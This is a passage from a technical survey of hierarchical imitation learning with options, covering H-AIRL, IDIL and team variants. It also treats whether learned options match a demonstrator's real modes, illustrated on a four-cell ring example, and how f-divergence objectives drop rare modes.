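Henderson and colleagues also found that forcing a policy with four options to use them equally could be harmful. When they relaxed the penalty for unequal use, two options usually fell out of use on Hopper and Walker, and one did on HalfCheetah, where learning became faster. An unused option therefore does not prove that the policy has lost a mode, since the task may need fewer options than the designer supplied.

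### A reward inside the discriminator: H-AIRL

Chen, Lan and Aggarwal give the reward the memory that OptionGAN lacks. Their method, hierarchical adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (H-AIRL), extends an algorithm that Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), known as AIRL. AIRL does not let the discriminator be an arbitrary classifier. It learns a function $f(s,a)$ and computes

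$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a|s)}.$$

In this formula, $D$ is the probability that the step came from the demonstrator, the reverse of the GAIL convention. The policy's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a|s)$. The policy therefore maximises $f$ plus its own entropy.

H-AIRL applies the same construction to the enlarged state $(s,o')$ and the enlarged action $(a,o)$, where $o'$ is the previous option and $o$ the current one:

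$$D(s,a,o,o') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,o,o')}{\exp f(s,a,o,o') + \pi_H(o|s,o')\,\pi_L(a|s,o)}.$$

The reward becomes $f - \log\pi_H - \log\pi_L$ and trains both policy levels. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal prove that maximising this reward minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between whole trajectories, options included, when $f$ describes the labelled demonstrations correctly. So, like Option-GAIL, the method can distinguish a walker that alternates its laps from one that chooses each lap by coin toss, if the labels are right.

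Each round of training has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its options.
2. Label the demonstrations with options drawn from the posterior network.
3. Train the posterior network to identify the options in the rollouts, where they are known.
4. Train $f$, through the discriminator, on the labelled demonstrations and the rollouts.
5. Update both policy levels on a weighted sum of the imitation reward and a directed-information term.

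The high-level policy uses attention to compare the current state and previous option with a learned vector for each option. It therefore tends to keep an option for as long as that option suits the state, and it has no separate termination rule.

### What the directed-information term rewards

The term is Chen, Lan and Aggarwal's correction to Directed-Info GAIL's bound. The correction keeps the entropy of the high-level policy's choice and gives the posterior network the resulting action as input. The network is recurrent, so it carries a summary of the whole history.

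The timing determines what the term measures. By the chain rule, the directed information at step $t$ splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{I(o_t;\,\text{history} \mid o_{1:t-1})}_{\text{predictable before acting}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(o_t;\,a_t,s_{t+1} \mid \text{history},\,o_{1:t-1})}_{\text{revealed by acting}}.$$

The history here ends with $s_t$. Directed-Info GAIL's measure contains only the left-hand part, while H-AIRL's bound equals the right-hand part if the posterior network is perfect.

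For the demonstrator that tosses a coin before each lap, the right-hand part contains all of the $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats per lap, because only the action reveals the direction.

For the demonstrator that strictly alternates, the correct options earn zero from this term because the next option is certain before the walker acts. Choosing a direction at random before every step would earn 0.693 nats four times per lap. The term rewards options that are unpredictable in advance and recognisable afterwards. This pushes identical options apart but also favours random switching, so the imitation reward has to supply the right order.

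The two rewards then settle on a compromise. Let $\alpha_1$ be the weight of the directed-information term and $\alpha_2$ that of the imitation reward. On the ring, with correct labels and an ideal discriminator and posterior network, the learned high-level policy in cell 0 satisfies

$$\pi_H \propto \pi_{H,E}^{\,\alpha_2/(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)},$$

where $\pi_{H,E}$ is the demonstrator's. With equal weights, a demonstrator that repeats a direction after one lap in ten produces an imitator that repeats it after one in four. A demonstrator that never repeats is safe, because any positive power of zero is zero. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal tune the weights for performance, and a small $\alpha_1$ keeps the distortion small.

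### Labelling recordings without looking ahead

On unlabelled recordings, H-AIRL alternates between inferring options and retraining, as Option-GAIL does. It infers the options with the recurrent posterior network instead of the Viterbi algorithm. The network samples one option at a time, using only the action at that step and what came before it.

For example, suppose again that each option takes its own direction with probability 0.9 and persists with probability 0.8, and that the recorded actions are clockwise, anticlockwise, clockwise. If the first label is "clockwise", an ideal network of this kind labels the second step "anticlockwise" with probability 0.69. Given the whole recording, that probability falls to 0.44, because the return to clockwise suggests that the middle step was a slip.

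Chen, Lan and Aggarwal's proof for their labelling procedure uses the posterior given the entire recording. This network does not provide that posterior when later actions are informative. On the noiseless ring, this difference disappears because each action immediately identifies its option.

### Results and a conflict over Directed-Info GAIL

Chen, Lan and Aggarwal tested H-AIRL on Hopper, Walker and AntPusher, their name for the obstacle-pushing task. They also removed one component at a time. Option-AIRL trains the policy without the directed-information term, and H-GAIL keeps that term but replaces AIRL's discriminator with an ordinary GAIL one. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations over three random seeds, measured after training converged:

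| Task | Demonstrator | H-AIRL | Option-AIRL | H-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,140 ± 712 | 3,502 ± 111 | 1,841 ± 401 | 2,574 ± 920 |
| Walker | 5,318 ± 100 | 4,354 ± 193 | 3,951 ± 631 | 3,813 ± 713 |
| AntPusher | 116.0 ± 4.0 | 113.9 ± 2.5 | 81.6 ± 39.8 | 80.2 ± 30.3 |

The directed-information term has its clearest effect on Hopper, where removing it nearly halves the score. On Walker, removing it changes the score by less than the spread between Option-AIRL's runs. The large spread on AntPusher suggests that the term mainly prevents some runs from failing badly, though three seeds are few for judging reliability.

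The demonstrators were again policies trained with PPO, so the scores are evidence of more effective training and not of a recovered switching rule.

In the same comparison, Directed-Info GAIL scored below plain GAIL, although Sharma and colleagues had found it slightly ahead on both Hopper and Walker. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal attribute the lower score to freezing the high-level policy, which prevents the adversarial stage from correcting that policy's accumulated errors.

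The explanation is plausible and consistent with the poor scores that Jing and colleagues obtained on three of four tasks after freezing Option-GAIL's high-level policy. But it does not explain why the same frozen network did no harm in Sharma and colleagues' own runs. H-AIRL and Directed-Info GAIL also differ in their discriminators, posterior networks and reinforcement learning algorithms. Running H-AIRL with its high-level policy frozen would isolate the effect of freezing, but Chen, Lan and Aggarwal do not report such a run. They write that they used the original authors' code for every baseline, so a faulty reimplementation is unlikely to be the cause, but different demonstrations or settings could still explain the conflicting results.

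### In what sense the learned function is a reward

When H-AIRL's policy matches the labelled demonstrations exactly, the discriminator outputs one half, which forces

$$f(s,a,o,o') = \log\pi_H(o|s,o') + \log\pi_L(a|s,o).$$

This $f$ is a reward in the sense that the demonstrator's policy is the one that maximises its expected sum plus entropy. Fixing the current option gives a separate reward for the actions under each option, and the term with $\pi_H$ rewards switching at the right moment. But $f$ is also the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy, so it specifies what the demonstrator does, which may not be what the demonstrator is trying to achieve.

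The distinction matters if the environment changes. On the ring, $f$ is zero for every step of the alternating demonstrator and minus infinity for every other step. Suppose we swap the effects of the two actions in cell 2, so that the clockwise action now leads back to cell 1. A new policy trained on $f$ would start a clockwise lap, reach cell 2 and take the clockwise action. It would then move back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever, earning the highest possible reward. A policy trained on a reward for completing laps would learn to use the other action in cell 2.

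Chen, Lan and Aggarwal evaluate only the learned policy, in the environment where it trained. They never freeze $f$ and train a new policy on it under changed dynamics, and OptionGAN's gravity experiments do not do this either. *oIRL* (2020) also combines adversarial inverse reinforcement learning with options and aims for robustness, but it is a different algorithm, so its results would not establish whether H-AIRL's $f$ works under changed dynamics.

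### A code for the task and options within it

MH-AIRL, by Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, extends H-AIRL to demonstrations of several tasks, with neither the tasks nor the options labelled. A task code stays fixed for the whole demonstration, as in InfoGAIL, while the options change from step to step. Both policy levels and the reward function take the task code as input.

Suppose one demonstrator on the ring reverses at each return to cell 0 and another at each return to cell 2. Both need the same clockwise and anticlockwise options. The task code only has to specify where the high-level policy switches, so recordings of either demonstrator can train both options. Chen, Tamboli and colleagues expect each task to need fewer demonstrations because of this sharing, and they propose reusing the low-level policies in tasks outside the training set.

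The objective adds a mutual-information bound for the task code to H-AIRL's two terms. Its posterior network infers the code from the whole trajectory, rather than from a single step as in InfoGAIL. The directed-information term is now conditioned on the task code, so it rewards only what the options contribute beyond the task.

Chen, Tamboli and colleagues report that their method performs better than earlier multi-task methods on simulated robots. The comparison depends partly on how they rebuilt those methods. On the project's code page, *Multi-task Hierarchical AIRL*, LucasCJYSDL describes rewriting each baseline, including Directed-Info GAIL and Option-GAIL, in the project's coding style to make the comparison fair.

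### Replacing the discriminator: IDIL

H-AIRL keeps the adversarial game, which Seo and Unhelkar drop in IDIL. They call the option an intent and train the policies for acting and switching separately:

| Problem | State | What the policy chooses | Distribution to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | $(s,o)$ | Action $a$ | $\rho(s,a,o)$ |
| Switching | $(s,o')$ | Intent $o$ | $\rho(s,o,o')$ |

The action policy trains with the current switching policy as part of its environment. The switching policy then trains with the updated action policy as part of its environment.

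In the ring example, the alternating walker and the walker that tosses a coin before each lap have the same $\rho(s,a,o)$, so the learner can learn from the acting problem only which way each option steps. The walkers differ in $\rho(s,o,o')$, so the learner has to learn when to reverse from the switching problem.

For each problem, IQ-Learn learns a Q-function, an estimate of the long-term value of each choice in each state. Each Q-function implies a reward, so IDIL in effect learns one reward for acting under each intent and another for changing intent. The joint version, IDIL-J, learns a single Q-function over both actions and intents.

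When the problems are solved in turn, progress on one can undo progress on the other. Seo and Unhelkar prove that the full objective does not increase if the policy updates are small and three estimates of the demonstrator's occupancy measure nearly agree. They therefore use low learning rates, but the algorithm does not ensure that the estimates nearly agree. One of the estimates also relies on intents inferred from single state-action pairs, the same substitution that weakens Option-GAIL's convergence proof.

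IDIL outscored Option-GAIL with two landmarks (16.2 against −10.5) and four (13.6 against −13.3), as it did with three and five. On Movers, where a person and a robot together carry boxes to a truck, IDIL scored −68.3, close to the human demonstrators' −67.6, while Option-GAIL scored −200.

Part of this advantage does not depend on modeling intents. On the simulated humanoid, whose demonstrator has no changing intent, IDIL scored 5,370 and Option-GAIL 458, but IQ-Learn, which does not model intents, scored 5,350. On Movers, IQ-Learn did slightly better than IDIL.

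Seo and Unhelkar therefore also measured how often each method identified the demonstrator's intent on test recordings. All the methods had the true intents for 20% of the training recordings, which made it possible to match learned intents with real ones. The table gives the share of time steps with the correct intent:

| Task | Chance | Option-GAIL | IDIL-J | IDIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three landmarks | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
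| Five landmarks | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| OneMover | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Movers | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

IDIL outperforms the other methods in every comparison. Neither IDIL nor IDIL-J uses a discriminator, so IDIL's lead over IDIL-J suggests that splitting the problem helps. The labels also improved the policy, raising IDIL's score with four landmarks from 13.6 to 24.6. But on Movers, IDIL still misidentified the intent in 40% of steps while performing about as well as the people it imitated, so a good return is weak evidence that the intents are right. The designer must also supply the number of intents, and the method doesn't use the fact that intents usually change more slowly than actions.

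### Teams and recorded options

*Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2025) extends IDIL to teams. Its method, the Deep Team Imitation Learner (DTIL), gives each team member an action policy and a rule for switching between subtasks. Each member observes only part of the environment, and DTIL labels and trains each one from that member's own observations and actions. The number of subtasks is again known in advance.

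The tests used 50 training demonstrations per task. In the Multi-Jobs tasks, two agents divide their time between two or three work sites. Flood and Movers are other two-agent tasks, and SMACv2 is a set of battles between teams of five. The comparison methods train IQ-Learn or Option-GAIL separately for each member. Scores are averages over three runs:

| Task and measure | Demonstrators | IQ-Learn | Option-GAIL | DTIL |
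|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two jobs, reward | 24.1 | 14.7 | 6.1 | 16.8 |
| Three jobs, reward | 28.7 | 27.8 | 7.4 | 27.0 |
| Movers, reward | −99 | −107 | −150 | −108 |
| Flood, reward | 4.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| SMACv2 Protoss, share of battles won | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| SMACv2 Terran, share of battles won | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

DTIL beats the team version of Option-GAIL on every task, but it is roughly level with IQ-Learn, which has no subtasks. Most of the gain over Option-GAIL therefore seems to come from removing the adversarial game. Among the first four tasks, DTIL has a sizeable lead over IQ-Learn in average reward only on the one with two jobs, where DTIL's runs varied by 5.9. Its score on that task rose to 21.6 when 20% of the demonstrations were labeled with their true subtasks.

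Subtasks are more clearly useful for interpreting what a team member is doing. With the same partial labels, DTIL identified the correct subtask in 57% to 78% of steps, depending on the task and the agent, compared with 25% to 68% for Option-GAIL. An older method, the Bayesian Team Imitation Learner, reached about 90% on Movers, but the policy it learned there scored no better than behavioural cloning. It trains without running its policy in the environment, so it can label a recording well and still fail when its own mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations.

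Another way to identify the options is to record them. In *SPLASH!* (2025), people control a team in a capture-the-flag game by pressing a key for one of seven ready-made behaviours, such as attacking, guarding or retreating. An agent continues a behaviour until the person presses another key, so each of the 50 demonstrations records the options and exactly when they switch. This removes the need to infer the options, but only for behaviours that the designers defined in advance.

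## Whether the recovered options are the demonstrator's own

A policy can perform well with options that its demonstrator never used. On Movers, for example, IDIL did about as well as the people it imitated but misidentified their intent in 40% of steps. An evaluation should therefore check separately whether the policy scores well, whether its codes predict behaviour, and whether its segments match the demonstrator's real modes.

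### What each measure tests

The return measures only how well the policy scores. A policy with the right state-action frequencies gets the same expected return even if its modes are in the wrong order or have the wrong labels.

Held-out likelihood tests prediction using the probability that the model gives to the actions in recordings kept out of training. On the ring, tracking the direction raises the average log-likelihood per step from −0.693 to 0. But the measure depends only on the predicted actions, so two models that predict the same actions with different options get the same score.

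Testing the segments requires the true modes, which have to come from outside the method. Label accuracy is the share of steps with the right mode, after matching codes to modes, like the 81.9% that Li and colleagues reported for overtaking. Normalized mutual information needs no matching. For codes $X$ and true modes $Y$, one version is

$$\mathrm{NMI}(X,Y) = \frac{I(X;Y)}{\min(H(X),H(Y))},$$

which ranges from 0 for unrelated labels to 1. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) uses this formula to measure overlap between the actions of different options, where a low value is better. For comparing codes with known modes, a high value is better.

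This version does not penalise splitting modes too finely. A method that divides two equally common modes into four equally common options still scores 1, as does one that gives every step its own option. Dividing by the average of the two entropies instead would lower the four-option score to 0.67. Boundary scores do penalise extra splits. Precision is the share of the method's switches that are real, recall is the share of real switches the method finds, and F1 combines the two.

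When there are no true labels, researchers often judge the segments by eye. On the pendulum task, Sharma and colleagues found one code for high speeds, one for slow movement near the target position and one for everything else, so the codes are not arbitrary. But speed and position are already in the state, so this pattern is no evidence that the demonstrator had three modes.

### Two labellings of the same walk

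Even unlimited data can leave the segments undetermined, as a calculation on the ring shows. The obvious labelling uses a clockwise option (C) and an anticlockwise option (N) and switches between them at each return to cell 0.

A second labelling uses different options. Option A goes clockwise from the even cells and anticlockwise from the odd cells, and option B does the reverse. The high-level policy keeps the current option in cell 0 and switches in every other cell. The table shows both labellings of the demonstrator's eight-step pattern:

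| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Direction, and label under C and N | C | C | C | C | N | N | N | N |
| Label under A and B | A | B | A | B | B | A | B | A |

The labelling by direction switches twice in eight steps and the other labelling switches six times, counting the change from step 8 back to step 1. Both reproduce the demonstrator exactly, so they have the same return and held-out likelihood.

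With two options, these are the only exact solutions, apart from swapping the options' names. Each option must prescribe a single direction in each cell to avoid errors, and the two directions must be opposite because the demonstrator leaves every cell in both directions.

A walker can arrive in cell 1 either clockwise from cell 0 or anticlockwise from cell 2. It has to continue in the same direction, but the high-level policy receives only the current cell and the previous option, so the previous option must differ between the two cases. The option that goes clockwise in cell 0 therefore also goes clockwise in cell 2. By the same argument for arrivals in cell 2, the option that goes clockwise in cell 1 also does so in cell 3. It remains open whether the option that goes clockwise in the even cells also does so in the odd cells. The options are C and N if it does, and A and B otherwise.

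The adversarial objectives do not favour either labelling. If Option-GAIL's policy uses A and B, the Viterbi algorithm also labels the demonstrations with A and B, and the option-occupancy measures match perfectly. Jing and colleagues' plots comparing rollouts with demonstrations would therefore look equally good with either labelling. H-AIRL's directed-information term is zero for both labellings because the next option is always certain in advance, and its reward function can be written for either.

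A preference for few switches breaks the tie. If the model assumes that an option persists with probability 0.8 in every cell, every eight steps multiply the odds in favour of the labelling by direction by 256. This advantage disappears if the high-level policy can learn a separate switching rule for each cell.

### Semicircles and the switching penalty

Sharma and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in Circle-World, where a point draws a circle clockwise and then retraces it anticlockwise. Without a switching penalty, their autoencoder divided the demonstrations into semicircles, which they call "a valid solution", though not the intuitive one.

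An autoencoder might settle on semicircles because they add little to its reconstruction loss. Suppose one code covers the way from the starting point to the far side and the other covers the way back. The code then determines the direction everywhere except at those two points. If the circle has 100 positions, only four of a demonstration's 200 steps remain ambiguous. The loss is averaged over all the steps, so these four add only about 0.014 nats per step, even though the policy has to guess at each of them and completes the whole pattern only one time in 16.

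To obtain the split by direction, Sharma and colleagues added a switching penalty $L_s$ to the autoencoder's loss. If $u$ is the code at one step and $v$ is the code at the next, this pair of steps contributes

$$\ell(u,v) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\max(|u|,\,|v|)},$$

where $|u|$ is the length of the vector $u$. The penalty $L_s$ adds up these contributions over the recording. Each code has one entry per possible value. If one entry is 1 and the rest are 0, the contribution is 0 when the code stays the same and 1 when it changes, so $L_s$ counts switches. Codes from the Gumbel-softmax method can also be mixtures. An even mixture of two codes costs 0.29 per step even if it never changes, so the penalty also favours definite codes.

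On the ring, any positive weight on $L_s$ gives the labelling by direction a lower loss than A and B. If the weight is too large, however, a single code that never changes has an even lower loss, because it has no switching penalty. That code doesn't help predict the direction, which adds $8 \times 0.693 = 5.55$ nats over eight steps. The labelling by direction is penalised for two switches instead, so its loss is lower only if the weight is below 2.77.

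The next table applies the measures to three ways of labelling the ring, with direction as the true mode. All three policies have the same state-action frequencies and so the same return:

| Codes | Switches in eight steps | Log-likelihood per step | NMI with direction | Boundary F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and N | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Way out" and "way back" | 4 | −0.347 | 0 | 0.67 |

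Options A and B predict every action, but on their own they carry no information about the direction. The semicircles' boundaries include both real ones, which gives a respectable F1, but the semicircle labels are no better than chance.

The penalty helps only if the demonstrator's modes change rarely. A demonstrator who followed rules A and B would produce identical recordings, and the penalty would select the wrong options. Sharma and colleagues describe the penalty as a prior that steers the solution towards human notions of a sub-task. Since they added it to correct a split that looked wrong, the final Circle-World segments are not independent evidence that the method finds real modes.

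Other option-learning methods have the same preference. *Learning Reusable Options for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2020) minimises the number of times options end, which is equivalent to minimising the number of decisions the high-level policy makes. It adds options one at a time until adding another no longer improves the objective.

### Changing the number of options

The designer usually chooses the number of options, so a natural check is to vary it. Jing and colleagues ran Option-GAIL on Hopper with two to six options. Whenever they allowed three or more, the policy used exactly three, with similar learning curves and switching patterns. With only two, it learned less well, which they attribute to the policy being less expressive. Directed-Info GAIL was similarly stable with eight codes instead of four, although Sharma and colleagues note that the codes were "not perfectly identical"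 across the state space.

This stability means that a designer who allows too many options does little harm, but it doesn't show that the demonstrator had three modes. The Hopper demonstrators were ordinary PPO policies, which a single option could in principle reproduce. The number three may reflect what the learner's networks can easily represent. On the ring, both exact labellings would also remain valid if a third option were added, and that option would go unused.

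Varying the number of options is more informative when the true subtasks are known. Shen (2022) did this in *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* with the Option-Controller Network, which learns by behavioural cloning instead of adversarial training. Each option has its own memory, and a controller chooses the next option only after the current one signals that it has finished. The demonstrations came from Craft, a grid world where an agent collects materials, and covered three tasks: wood then iron, iron then grass, and grass then wood.

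With three options, normalized mutual information between the options and the true subtasks reached 1 in four of five runs. The score fell considerably when Shen removed a temperature setting that makes the controller learn more slowly than the options. It stayed close to 1 with more than three options but was only 0.4 with two. If each subtask filled a third of the time and one option cleanly covered two of them, the score would be at least 0.58 under any of the usual normalizations, so the two options probably also mixed the subtasks in other ways.

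Shen also ran each option by itself, and each completed one subtask in at least 95% of attempts and the others in at most 7%. This test can distinguish between options that predict the recordings equally well. On the ring, a walker that keeps option C goes round in laps, while a walker that starts in cell 0 and keeps option A steps back and forth between cells 0 and 1. We still can't tell which of these is right without knowing what the demonstrator was doing.

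Several features of the experiment made the options easier to recover than they would be from a single recording of a driver. The data identified the task for each demonstration and included 6,000 demonstrations per task. Each subtask also began one task and ended another, so none always appeared in the same place.

### A guarantee for expectation-maximization

Zhang and Paschalidis analyze expectation-maximization on one long recording without option labels. They prove that, under stated assumptions, the algorithm converges to the demonstrator's true parameters given unlimited data, and with high probability to a region around them when the recording is finite.

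The main assumption is that the demonstrator has a policy of the kind being fitted, with a known number of options and a known parametric form. Zhang and Paschalidis also add a failure mechanism. Whenever an option would continue, there is a small, known probability that a random draw from all the options replaces it. This makes it easier to prove that the influence of the starting point fades over time. The policies must also give every choice a positive probability, and the starting distribution must be stationary, meaning the distribution stays the same at later steps.

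The ring demonstrator violates these assumptions because it never steps the wrong way. In this model, the choice of a new option also depends only on the current state, so the two direction options cannot reliably alternate.

The guarantee also cannot hold from every starting point unless the parameters are restricted. Swapping the names of two options leaves the likelihood unchanged, so an algorithm that starts at the swapped solution would not improve the likelihood by leaving it. The same would apply to options that differ in more than name but fit equally well.

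Zhang and Paschalidis acknowledge that the number of options and the form of the policies are usually unknown. A common approach is to use a neural network and choose the number of options by cross-validation. Cross-validation compares predictions on held-out data, so on the ring it could not distinguish A and B from C and N.

### Subtasks as selections

Qiu, Zheng and Zhang (2024), in *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery*, argue that actions bring about a subgoal, and that the recordings contain only actions that serve the chosen subgoal. In causal terms, this makes the subgoal a selection variable, a common effect of state and action that determines which data are recorded. A subtask could instead be modeled as a confounder, which influences both state and action, or as an intermediate variable, through which the state influences the action.

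Statistical tests can tell whether a subgoal is a selection (a common effect of state and action), a confounder or an intermediate variable. Conditioning on a common effect makes its causes dependent, while conditioning on a confounder or an intermediate variable removes the dependence it created. So if state and action are still dependent once the subgoal is known, the subgoal is a selection. This result assumes that the independences in the data match the causal graph and that the subgoal has the same role at every step. The simplest version also assumes that the subgoal has only one role, but an extension allows several kinds of hidden variable at once.

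Qiu and colleagues applied the tests to 100 simulated drives along two routes. State and action were clearly dependent given the subgoal, and the tests showed no sign that the subgoal affected the next state once the state and action were known. Both results fit their account.

These tests need the subgoals' values as input, so they identify a variable's role but not where one segment ends and the next begins. They could even mislead if used to choose labels. Under option C, the action is the same in every cell, so state and action are independent and C and N fail the test. Under option A, the action depends on the cell, so A and B pass. This remains true if every option takes the wrong direction in 10% of steps.

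To segment the recordings, Qiu and colleagues define subtasks as the smallest set of options that can generate them, with different options wherever the same state requires different policies. On the ring, both exact labellings use two options, so this definition does not distinguish between them.

Their algorithm adds further preferences. It reconstructs the recording from a set of templates, each up to $L$ steps long:

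$$x_t \approx \sum_j \sum_{k<L} h_j(t-k)\,w_j(k).$$

$x_t$ is the state and action at step $t$, $w_j(k)$ is the content of template $j$ at $k$ steps after its start, and $h_j$ marks when that template starts. One penalty pushes the values of $h_j$ towards 0 or 1, another pushes the number of starts down, and a third discourages overlap in what the templates explain.

The recovered boundaries also depend on the maximum length $L$. On the ring with $L=4$, an exact reconstruction needs a new template at least every four steps, for example at the start of each lap. With $L=8$, a single template can cover both laps and start half as often, so the reversal is no longer a boundary.

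On sequences made of three-step blocks of colour, the algorithm found the boundaries with an F1 of 0.99, compared with 0.91 for an earlier method, LOVE. Qiu and colleagues supplied the true number of subtasks, and took LOVE's score from the LOVE paper, where the input was images instead of single numbers. In a simulated kitchen, a policy they trained on the learned subtasks earned higher returns than Directed-Info GAIL, Option-GAIL and H-AIRL on new combinations of familiar subtasks. This is evidence that the subtasks are reusable, which the return on the original task would not show, but it does not compare them with the demonstrator's modes.

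### Several demonstrators and a few labels

A more recent result concerns hidden actions, not options, but the ambiguity is closely related. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) considers recordings that contain observations without actions. For one demonstrator, the distribution of the next observation is a mixture,

$$p(\cdot\,|\,o) = \sum_a p(\cdot\,|\,o,a)\,\pi(a\,|\,o),$$

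where $o$ is the current observation. Many combinations of actions and effects give the same mixture. From cell 0 on the ring, for example, the demonstrator moves to cells 1 and 3 equally often. Two actions with definite directions would explain this, and so would two actions that each lead to a random neighbour.

Recordings from several known demonstrators can resolve the ambiguity if the demonstrators choose actions with different probabilities but each action has the same effects for all of them. According to the theory, for a finite set of observations, the recordings then determine the actions in each state up to a permutation of their names, which may differ from state to state. With continuous observations, continuity and a condition that keeps the actions distinct leave one permutation for all states, which a small amount of labelled data can determine.

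Options A and B are such a state-by-state permutation of C and N, with the names swapped in the odd cells. On the ring, more demonstrators would not help to tell the two pairs apart. Every step moves between an even cell and an odd one, so the current cell is always enough to tell whether the previous option's name was swapped, and any switching rule for C and N has an equivalent rule for A and B. A preference for options that act similarly in neighbouring cells would favour C and N, as does a preference for few switches.

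A few labels would also settle the question. On the ring, knowing that two successive steps of one lap belong to the same option is enough, because A and B always change there. Labels are hard to collect, so *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* makes them optional and accepts them for only a small part of the recordings.

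## How modes are lost: dropped modes, ignored codes and gaps in the demonstrations

On the ring, the labellings C/N and A/B both use two options and reproduce every recorded step, so they differ only in how they describe the demonstrator. Training can also lose some of the demonstrated behaviour. A policy may omit a mode, spread its codes over the modes in the wrong proportions, stop using its codes, or reach a situation that no recording covers.

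### The cost of omitting a mode

Suppose 80% of the recorded steps belong to a common mode and 20% to a rare one, and the two modes share no state-action pairs. An imitator that reproduces only the common mode has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.075 from the demonstrator, where the maximum is 0.693. If the rare mode made up only 1% of the steps, omitting it would give a divergence of 0.0035.

With the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the penalty depends on the direction. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_\pi)$, averages over the demonstrator's steps and is infinite if the imitator never takes some of them. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E)$, averages over the imitator's steps, which exclude the omitted ones. The only penalty is therefore for taking the common steps too often, and it equals $\log(1/0.8) = 0.223$.

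| Imitator of an 80/20 demonstrator | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common mode only | infinite | 0.075 | 0.223 |
| Rare mode only | infinite | 0.423 | 1.609 |
| Both modes, half the time each | 0.193 | 0.051 | 0.223 |

If a policy can produce both modes in the right proportions, doing so brings all three divergences to zero, so omitting a mode is not the best solution under any of them. To explain why omission still happens, we need to look at the policy's reward.

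All three are f-divergences, which compare two distributions through a convex function $f$ of their ratio. *f*-divergences also have a lower bound that a discriminator can maximise, as *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) explains:

$$D_f = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi\, f\!\left(\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi}\right) \;\ge\; \max_T\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[T(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[f^*(T(s,a))].$$

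Here $T$ is the discriminator and $f^*$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) turn this bound into a family of algorithms that alternate between improving $T$ and improving the policy. GAIL without its entropy term is the Jensen–Shannon case, and they show that behavioural cloning minimises forward KL.

The policy's reward for a step is $f^*(T)$. With the best discriminator, it depends only on the ratio $u = \rho_E/\rho_\pi$. Leaving out constants, it is $u$ for forward KL, $\log u$ for reverse KL and $\log(1+u)$ for Jensen–Shannon, which is GAIL's usual $-\log D$. The next table gives these rewards for an imitator that spends 99% of its steps in the common mode and 1% in the rare one:

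| Kind of step | Ratio $u$ | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common mode | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.59 | −0.21 |
| Rare mode | 20 | 20 | 3.04 | 3.00 |
| Absent from the demonstrations | 0 | 0 | 0 | minus infinity |

Rare steps receive the highest reward under every divergence, but an imitator that has stopped taking them never receives that reward, so it gets no signal to resume. On the ring, one random anticlockwise step is enough to rediscover the missing direction, but overtaking takes many coordinated steps, which a car is unlikely to produce by chance. Behavioural cloning avoids this problem because it averages its loss over the demonstrations, which always include the rare mode.

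### Covering every mode or settling on one

Researchers disagree about which error GAIL tends to make. According to Ke and colleagues, the Jensen–Shannon divergence covers all the modes and may fill the space between them with behaviour that nobody demonstrated. Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, describe GAIL as mode-seeking, meaning it concentrates on some modes and neglects others.

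Ke and colleagues use the example of a demonstrator who passes a tree on the left or right equally often. A policy that outputs a single Gaussian distribution of fixed width may be unable to represent both choices without also steering into the tree. It then has to make one error or the other. For illustration, let each route be a single outcome and let the policy either choose one side or cover both sides equally and sometimes hit the tree:

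| Imitator | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | infinite | 0.216 | 0.693 |
| Both sides, hits the tree one time in three | 0.405 | 0.132 | infinite |
| Both sides, hits the tree half the time | 0.693 | 0.216 | infinite |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives the same penalty for missing half of the demonstrations as for spending half the time on something never demonstrated. Minimising it therefore leads to whichever error is smaller, so GAIL can make either error, depending on what its policy can represent. GAIL can also drop modes when its policy could represent all of them, because the policy learns only from its own rollouts.

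Ke and colleagues argue that reverse KL fails more safely in the tree example, because passing on one side is enough. They report that their reverse-KL method settled on one of the demonstrator's modes in their tests, while the other divergences led to unsafe mixtures of modes. They acknowledge that the method's discriminator must learn a complicated function and that the optimisation may converge slowly.

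Their argument applies when the modes are alternatives. When a robot has to reach and then grasp, reaching alone does not complete the task, so settling on one mode is not a safe failure.

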